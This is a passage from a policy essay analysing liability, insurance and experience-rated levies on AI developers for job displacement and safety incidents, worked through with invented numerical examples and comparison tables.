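Trout and colleagues point out a similar bias in the figures AI companies already publish. A company that spends more on detecting abuse reports more of it.

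One reply is to fine developers heavily for incidents they don't report. For this to work, the fine must be at least the charge divided by the chance that someone else discovers the incident:

| Chance of discovery by someone else | Smallest fine that makes hiding as costly as a $10 million charge |
|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 1% | $1 billion |

California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too low to deter developers from hiding incidents. If a hidden incident has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the expected fine is at most $100,000, so a developer would save money by hiding any incident that would cost more than that to report. Canadian employers have a similar incentive to hide workplace injuries, because fines are small and rare.

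Even a large fine may not persuade a developer to look for incidents. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't look has no deadline to meet. To give developers a reason to look, the state would have to fine them for every incident that someone else found first, whether or not they knew about it.

With a fine of $100 million per missed incident and a 10 percent chance of discovery, the thorough developer in the example would pay $80 million for the incidents it reported and an expected $20 million for the two it missed. The careless one would pay $10 million for reported incidents and an expected $90 million for missed ones. Both totals are $100 million, so looking harder would still save nothing. If the fine were $150 million, the expected totals would be $110 million for the thorough developer and $145 million for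 the careless one. Being thorough would then save money if the additional review cost less than $35 million.

A larger penalty can therefore work in principle, but nobody knows the chance of discovery. It may be well below 10 percent for a brief intrusion that the victim never notices, and the necessary fine could then bankrupt a small developer over an honest oversight. Audits and reports from victims would make discovery more likely, so the fine could be lower. California already lets members of the public report incidents.

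Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymous database like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near-accidents. Developers would have less reason to hide incidents from it, but anonymous reports couldn't be used to set an individual company's levy rate.

### The AI insurance now on sale

Most insurance for AI still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Professional liability insurance may cover a developer whose software gives wrong information, and general liability insurance may cover one whose model injures someone through a physical product. Insurers call this silent coverage. In March 2026, it made up over 90 percent of their exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), according to Trout and colleagues. Trout also found that brokers expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, including copyright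 claims.

Since January 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have written their own exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage.

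A few insurers now sell explicit AI coverage, either as an addition to a cyber policy or separately. It covers losses from problems such as invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these policies as expensive and often narrow.

They also recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the developer's underlying model, at least for now, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. This would protect insurers, but the bank's premium would then give the bank no reason to prefer a developer with safer models.

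### Setting premiums by testing

Because insurers have so few AI claims to work with, Trout and colleagues propose a premium based largely on tests:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × shared-risk factor / (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 2 million conversations a year, one in a million goes seriously wrong, and each serious error costs $50,000. The expected loss is $100,000. The insurer takes off 20 percent for good safeguards, adds 50 percent because errors in banking are costly, and adds another 25 percent because one flaw could affect many customers. With a profit margin of 20 percent, the premium is $187,500.

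If the bank improves the agent and new tests show half as many errors, the premium falls to $93,750 at the next renewal. The bank averages only two claims a year, so a premium based on its claims record would take much longer to reflect the improvement.

Trout and colleagues give another reason not to rely on past claims. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, it would double nine times during a three-year look-back period, so the oldest claims would concern systems far less capable than those the insurer now covers.

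However, like the old schedule rating of factories, this method rewards developers only for what the insurer thinks to check, and the insurer's tests may not cover a failure that later causes harm.

### Trout's case for compulsory catastrophe insurance

Trout argues that ordinary AI insurance would do little to make developers more careful, because customers already punish a company whose product makes frequent small mistakes, and existing policies cover many of the resulting claims. Developers have the least incentive to prevent catastrophes that mostly hurt people who aren't their customers. They are also racing one another for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and much of the benefit of one company's safety research goes to its competitors.

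Trout compares two laws. The first would require many developers and their customers to carry broad coverage, perhaps up to $100 million each. Insurers would compete for this new business, set rough prices and learn from claims as they came in. With so many small policies, they would have little reason to study any one customer closely. They would exclude catastrophes from coverage if the law allowed it, and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries known as captives.

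The second law, which Trout prefers, would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of coverage for specified catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Captive insurers that cover only their parent company wouldn't qualify. An insurer that could lose that much on any of a handful of customers would have good reason to employ its own experts and inspect each developer before anything went wrong.

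Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. Trout reports that they might charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit a year for coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for a typical cyber policy. At that price, $2 billion of coverage would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, but Trout expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. The government should therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers refuse.

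A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology better than outside insurers do. It could also fund safety research that no single member would pay for. Liability does little to encourage research whose benefits go mostly to others, according to work published by the Institute for Law & AI. But the members would control their own inspector and share the cost of one another's accidents, as in nuclear power.

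Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would probably benefit from wider demand for AI insurance. The article discloses the connection and states that AIUC did not fund the research. Trout makes a similar case for a general audience in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, written with Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, who co-founded AIUC. Dattani also sits on the board of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Kvist sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety.

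*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has three AIUC employees among its authors, along with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon. The paper discloses that AIUC runs one of the four AI safety standards it compares.

### What cyber insurance achieved

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can make AI developers safer, because cyber insurers failed to make their customers more secure. Companies kept most attacks secret, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details, and competition discouraged them from asking for more. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company often paid the same whether or not it improved its security.

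Insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because a victim might use the information in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI liability to have a similar effect, with insurers helping developers avoid lawsuits rather than prevent accidents.

Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack alone cost insurers about $3 billion, they paid out only 32 percent of the year's premiums. This shows that insurers charged enough in total, but Trout acknowledges that it doesn't show they charged careless customers more than careful ones.

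Claims rose sharply a few years later. Trout blames the pandemic, but Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransomware claims to 2019 and 2020, so it may have started before COVID-19. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Other evidence is more favorable to insurers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication common. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25 percent for companies with excellent security. They also argue that monitoring customers reduces losses, because the best quarter of cyber insurers have much lower losses than the market. But they rank the insurers by those same losses, so the best quarter would have lower losses even if monitoring had no effect.

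Trout concedes that insurers may struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Insurers could still charge more to a company that deploys more AI in riskier industries. This might slow deployment but, like Shavell's flat tax on oil tankers, it wouldn't reward precautions. To reward them, insurers would have to make particular precautions a condition of coverage, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that experts don't yet agree on which ones work.

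Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require incident reports, and they praise SB 53 for doing so. But the law defines incidents so narrowly that it will probably produce little of the data they want. A law that also covered near-misses and smaller harms would be more useful to insurers and regulators.

### Developers that could not pay

Liability insurance covers only what a company legally owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, therefore argues that compulsory insurance is unlikely to work without liability. If no court would hold a developer responsible for an attack that used its model, the insurer would have nothing to pay and so no reason to inspect the developer.

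The opposite problem is a harm too large for the developer to pay for. Trout estimates that private insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay that much themselves, but smaller developers might not be able to.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, is concerned with even larger disasters. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether one million or two million people died.

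Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million of it. A precaution that costs $200 million and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but would save the developer just $25 million.

Weil's solution, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If courts charged the developer in advance for the disaster it couldn't pay for, it would have a reason to prevent one. In the example, they would need to recover the missing $950 million of expected harm from whatever smaller accidents occurred:

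| Smaller accidents expected for each catastrophe | Punitive damages needed per accident |
|---|---|
| 10 | $95 billion |
| 100 | $9.5 billion |
| 1,000 | $950 million |

If there were only ten such accidents for each catastrophe, the damages would exceed everything the developer owned, so the method works only if such accidents are frequent relative to catastrophes. A court would also have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster, which is at least as hard as pricing an insurance policy. A developer that expected to pay $950 million for a near-disaster would have a strong reason to hide it.

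Trout has suggested that the government could insure against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. Trout describes these premiums as effectively a Pigouvian tax. The government would collect them before any disaster, so a developer couldn't escape the charge by going bankrupt afterwards. But the government would still need a way to tell which developers were the most dangerous.

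## An experience-rated levy on AI developers, worked through

There is no experience-rated levy on AI developers to study, so the best available test is to design one and see where it fails. The two levies below, one on job displacement and one on incidents, use invented numbers. Each has to meet the three conditions in the opening section, which cover control, counting and the size of the charge.

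### Splitting the bill for 10,000 layoffs

Two developers supply all the AI in a country, one with 60 percent of sales and the other with 40 percent. Employers attribute 10,000 layoffs to AI in a year, and the government charges developers $10,000 per layoff, or $100 million in total. The larger developer's models led to 6,000 of the layoffs and the smaller one's to 4,000.

If officials could trace every layoff to a model, the larger developer would owe $60 million for the 6,000 layoffs its models caused, and halving them would save it $30 million. But officials can rarely even establish that AI caused a layoff, as New York's notices showed. The simplest alternative is to divide the total levy among developers according to their sales.

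Each developer would owe the same as before, but preventing layoffs would save it less. If the larger developer halves its layoffs, the total bill falls by $30 million, to $70 million. Its 60 percent share falls from $60 million to $42 million, so it saves $18 million. Its competitor saves the other $12 million without changing anything.

The more developers there are, the less each one keeps:

| Developer's share of sales | Saved by preventing one layoff | Saved by halving its own layoffs | Saved by halving them if officials could trace each one |
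|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6,000 | $18 million | $30 million |
| 40% | $4,000 | $8 million | $20 million |
| 10% (ten equal developers) | $1,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 1% (100 equal developers) | $100 | $5,000 | $500,000 |

If ten equal developers each have $1 billion in sales, each owes $10 million, or 1 percent of its sales. A developer that prevented all 1,000 of its layoffs would still owe $9 million. If it instead sold another $100 million of software to hospitals that dismissed nobody, its bill would rise by about $890,000, which makes the levy close to a tax on sales.

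That may be good enough if the purpose is to help people who lose their jobs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests the American vaccine injury fund as a model for harms whose cause is uncertain. An excise tax on every dose pays for the fund, and roughly 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't decide whether the vaccine caused the injury. People get compensation without a long argument over causes, but a flat tax per dose gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines.

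Courts have split damages by sales before, in cases over DES, a pregnancy drug that hundreds of companies sold and that caused cancer in some users' daughters decades later. But according to *Beyond Market Share Liability*, courts have required the products to be interchangeable, because otherwise a company with a safer product would pay for its competitors' greater risks. AI products aren't interchangeable, as the earlier comparison of call-center software with a tool for nurses' notes showed.

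The government could weight each developer's share by risk. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes that cost more than the responsible developer can pay. The other developers would cover the rest, in shares based on measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Because these mostly measure a developer's size, a developer that made its models safer without making them smaller would owe just as much, unless the formula also included some measure of care.

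### Getting the incentive back

Officials may not need to trace every layoff. Mungan (2024), in *Market Share Liability versus (Random) Strict Liability*, models companies that choose both how much to produce and how safe to make it. Charging only the company a court identifies gives that company at least as much reason to be careful as splitting the bill by market share, provided the chance of identifying it is at least its market share. With ten equal developers, officials would have to trace only one layoff in ten to match the split. If they traced one in five, a developer would save an average of $2,000 for each layoff it prevented, twice what it would save under the split. They could also charge $50,000 for each traced layoff, which would raise the average saving to the full $10,000.

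This works less well in a concentrated market, because in the first example officials would have to trace 60 percent of the layoffs caused by the larger developer's products to match the split. A developer could also make the layoffs its products cause harder to trace, for instance by selling through other software companies.

Another option is to split the bill by sales unless a developer proves that it caused fewer layoffs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a similar burden of proof in the American law on cleaning up toxic sites. Developers with good records would offer this proof, which would raise the average bill for the rest and encourage those with the next-best records to do the same. But the proof would have to come from customers, and a developer could collect statements from them saying they had dismissed people for other reasons.

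Economists who study water pollution have a bolder solution, called an ambient tax, for when nobody can tell which farm a chemical came from. *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden* analyzes this tax, under which each polluter pays for everyone's pollution. If each of the ten developers paid $10,000 for every AI layoff in the country, each would save the full $10,000 by preventing one. Together they would owe $1 billion for $100 million of harm, but the government could avoid this overcharge by taxing only layoffs above a target. With a target of 9,000 layoffs, each developer would owe $10 million, the same as under the split.

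The arithmetic is correct, but developers would bear a very large risk. If a recession led employers to attribute another 5,000 layoffs to AI, each developer would owe an extra $50 million, however careful it had been. The tax also works only if developers recognize that their own decisions affect the total, which a company with 60 percent of the market is more likely to do than one with 1 percent.

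### What a developer controls and what an employer decides

Even if job losses could be traced perfectly, a developer would have little control over whether its customers cut jobs. For example, two insurers buy the same model at the same price. One dismisses 100 claims handlers, while the other keeps its handlers and takes on more business. The developer owes a levy of $1 million for the first sale and nothing for the second, although it did the same thing for both insurers.

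A developer has some influence. It can build a tool that drafts replies for staff instead of one that answers customers by itself, charge more for full automation, or sell mainly to employers that are short of workers. But only the employer using the tool decides whether to dismiss people, retrain them, find them other work or wait for them to leave.

Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a corrective tax can change behavior only if the payer can still reduce the thing it taxes. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue would compensate victims of some kinds of AI through a federal scheme modeled on workers' compensation. For a similar reason, he would exclude financial advice, since covering it would make AI advisors insurers of market losses they can't control. A developer that paid for every layoff by its customers would be in a similar position during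 a recession, although it has more influence over automation than an advisor has over the stock market.

A developer could use its contracts to pass the levy on to the customers that decide on layoffs. If its terms required customers to repay $10,000 for each layoff, the insurer that dismissed 100 people would owe the $1 million. But the developer would then do little more than collect the levy, and the government could have charged the insurer directly.

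Such a clause also requires the developer to know who its customers' customers are. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon," meaning that companies see little of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. If the insurer bought its claims software from a specialist that rents the model from the developer, the developer might never have heard of the insurer.

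Charging the employer can still influence developers, because an employer that pays for layoffs has a reason to prefer tools that help its staff. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models similar feedback in medicine. In the model, doctors are liable if they give disadvantaged patients the wrong treatment by relying on a tool that works less well for those patients, and the developer takes the doctors' reaction into account when designing the tool. As liability rises, doctors can go from overusing the tool to underusing it and back to overusing it, because higher liability can lead to a better tool that they then rely on too heavily. A charge on employers might have similarly complicated effects on what developers build.

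A single charge of $10,000 would rarely stop an employer from replacing a worker with AI, whoever pays it. In the earlier examples, $18,000 of AI replaces a $60,000 job. If that AI costs its developer $8,000 to supply, the employer and the developer together gain $52,000 a year. The charge might still persuade the developer to spend a few thousand dollars per job on a product that kept the worker useful.

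### Passing the levy on

Congressman Greg Casar wants AI providers to pay his proposed tax, not consumers. But a law can decide only who sends the money to the government. In a competitive market, the standard formula for who bears a tax is:

customers' share = response of supply to price / (response of supply to price + response of demand to price)

If a 1 percent rise in price leads developers to supply 3 percent more and customers to buy 1 percent less, customers bear three quarters of the tax. Nobody seems to have good estimates of these responses for AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favor a tax on tokens, and in *Position* they list the effect on prices among the questions economists still need to model.

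Faivre and Cen point out that a corrective tax can work partly by raising prices, so that customers use less of the harmful product. That holds if the harm depends on how much people use the product, but layoffs depend more on what customers use AI for. If the ten developers in the example each raised their prices by 1 percent to cover the split bill, the employer replacing the $60,000 job would pay an extra $180, and so would a hospital that spent $18,000 on AI and dismissed nobody.

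Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses sell to other businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. That design makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would apparently exempt much of the AI that employers use to replace their staff.

One advantage of an experience-rated levy is that developers with worse records find it harder to pass the full amount on to customers. If one developer owes $10 million and an equally large competitor with a worse record owes $20 million, both can raise prices enough to cover the first $10 million. If the competitor raises prices further to cover the rest, its customers can switch. It either absorbs the extra cost or loses business, so it has a reason to improve. The advantage disappears when the government splits the bill by sales, since every developer then pays the same rate. It is also weaker if customers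 have built their systems around one model and can't easily leave.

### Two developers and their incident records

Developers have more control over incidents than over layoffs. The second levy applies to two developers with the same amount of business, one averaging one serious incident a year and the other averaging two. Each incident does $10 million of harm to other people, and officials find every incident.

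Even with perfect counting, luck hides much of the difference between the two developers. If their counts follow independent Poisson distributions, the safer developer's count is at least as high as the riskier one's in about 39 percent of single years, including 21 percent in which they tie and 18 percent in which the safer developer's is higher. Over five years, the chance that the safer developer's total is at least as high falls to about 12 percent.

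The credibility formula from the opening section gives a k of 6 for these two developers, which produces the following weights:

| Look-back period | Chance the safer developer's record is no better | Credibility weight | Saved by preventing one $10 million incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 53% | 0.08 | $0.8 million |
| 1 year | 39% | 0.14 | $1.4 million |
| 3 years | 20% | 0.33 | $3.3 million |
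| 5 years | 12% | 0.45 | $4.5 million |

If the riskier developer could halve its incidents by spending $4 million a year, it would prevent $10 million of harm a year. Only the five-year record would make this spending worthwhile for the developer, and only if it didn't mind waiting for the savings. Spread over five years and discounted at 20 percent a year, the $4.5 million saving is worth $2.7 million, less than the $4 million spent.

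Developers often replace their models within months, which makes a long record even less useful. If each model lasts six months, a five-year record covers ten models, nine of which are no longer on sale. The record is still evidence about the company if its habits carry over from one model to the next. But if the riskier developer cut its incident rate from 2 a year to 1, its five-year average would still be 1.8 after the first year and would not reach 1 until the end of the fifth. A careful developer that became reckless would benefit from its old record for just as long.

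Counting minor incidents would help a lot. If they were 20 times as common as serious ones and the riskier developer still had twice as many, six months of data would be misleading only about 4 percent of the time, and the credibility weight would be 0.63. Nuclear insurers look at minor faults for the same reason. But developers find many of their own minor incidents, so counting them would penalize disclosure even more than a levy on serious incidents would.

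### Whose incident it was

Officials would also have to decide which incidents belong on a developer's record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests dividing an AI system into layers and holding each company liable for the layers it controls. In the earlier chatbot example, the bank would pay for errors caused by an old price list, and the developer would pay when the model invented a number. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* would likewise reduce a developer's liability when someone downstream removes its safeguards.

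The rule is sensible but hard to apply. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users know best how they will use a system but may not know its weaknesses, so no one in the chain has all the relevant information. Many incidents also have more than one cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis of accident law to this problem. Liability should go to whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, but if several companies can each reduce it, charging only one gives the others too little reason to do so.

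Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that developers should bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because the companies using the models can then do less to prevent harm. This is a good reason to charge developers for incidents but not for layoffs, since an employer still chooses whom to dismiss however autonomous the model is.

Contracts could undo the allocation. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies. Its model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the responsible companies. For a levy, the best rule on contracts probably depends on the event. Making an employer repay the charge for layoffs puts the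 cost on the company that decides whether to make them, but a bank that has to repay the charge for a flawed model can't retrain it.

### Open models, new companies and foreign suppliers

When an employer runs an open model itself, there may be no sale to tax and no supplier that knows about the layoffs. If paid services passed on a levy of $10,000 per layoff, an employer planning 100 layoffs could save $1 million by switching to a model it runs itself. Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosted models as a core problem for their token tax. They suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that reports how companies use them. That might show that an insurer was running a large model, but not whether it had dismissed anyone because of the model.

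The levy could be charged to whoever published the model, but the publisher may have earned nothing from the insurer and can't change the model's price or withdraw the insurer's copy. Incidents are a little different because a publisher can foresee that some people will remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so a levy could reasonably influence its decision to release the model. A charge after the first incident would come too late to take back the copies already in use.

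A developer could escape its record by launching each model through a new subsidiary, but a common-control rule like the one Congress adopted against shell companies in 2004 should prevent that. A harder case would be a small, independent firm that adapts a developer's model and sells it for risky uses. Faivre and Cen ask whether such a firm should count as a developer at all. The EU AI Act treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, which would keep later incidents off the original developer's record, even if the original model partly caused them.

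A developer would gain little by moving abroad if the levy applied where customers are, as Irwin and colleagues propose for tokens. If a foreign developer with no local office ignored the bill, the government could charge the developer's customers at the class rate, as many countries already make businesses pay value-added tax on services they buy from abroad. But officials would see few of the incidents that happened in other countries, so a foreign developer's record could look better than it was. A small country might also struggle to keep such a levy, because the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies.

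### The designs side by side

The table also includes a design from AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), in which companies that use more AI would pay more into an insurance fund for displaced workers. This would be easier to run than a charge on layoffs, but an employer that kept all its staff would pay as much as one that dismissed them. The amounts for the other designs come from the invented examples above.

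| Who pays | Event | Strength of the incentive | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Layoffs traced to its model | $10,000 per layoff, but the employer decides | Sell through other software companies |
| All developers, by sales | All AI layoffs | $6,000 per layoff with 60% of sales, $1,000 with 10% | Bundle AI with other products to report lower AI sales |
| Each developer | All AI layoffs above a national target | $10,000 per layoff, with a large risk from other companies' layoffs | Persuade customers to give other reasons for layoffs |
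| Deploying employer | Its own AI layoffs | $10,000 per layoff | Give another reason, or don't replace people who leave |
| Deploying employer | Its use of AI | Nothing per layoff | Run an open model privately |
| Developer | Serious incidents over three years | A third of the harm | Don't look for incidents |
| Developer | Minor incidents over six months | 63% of the charge | Don't record them |
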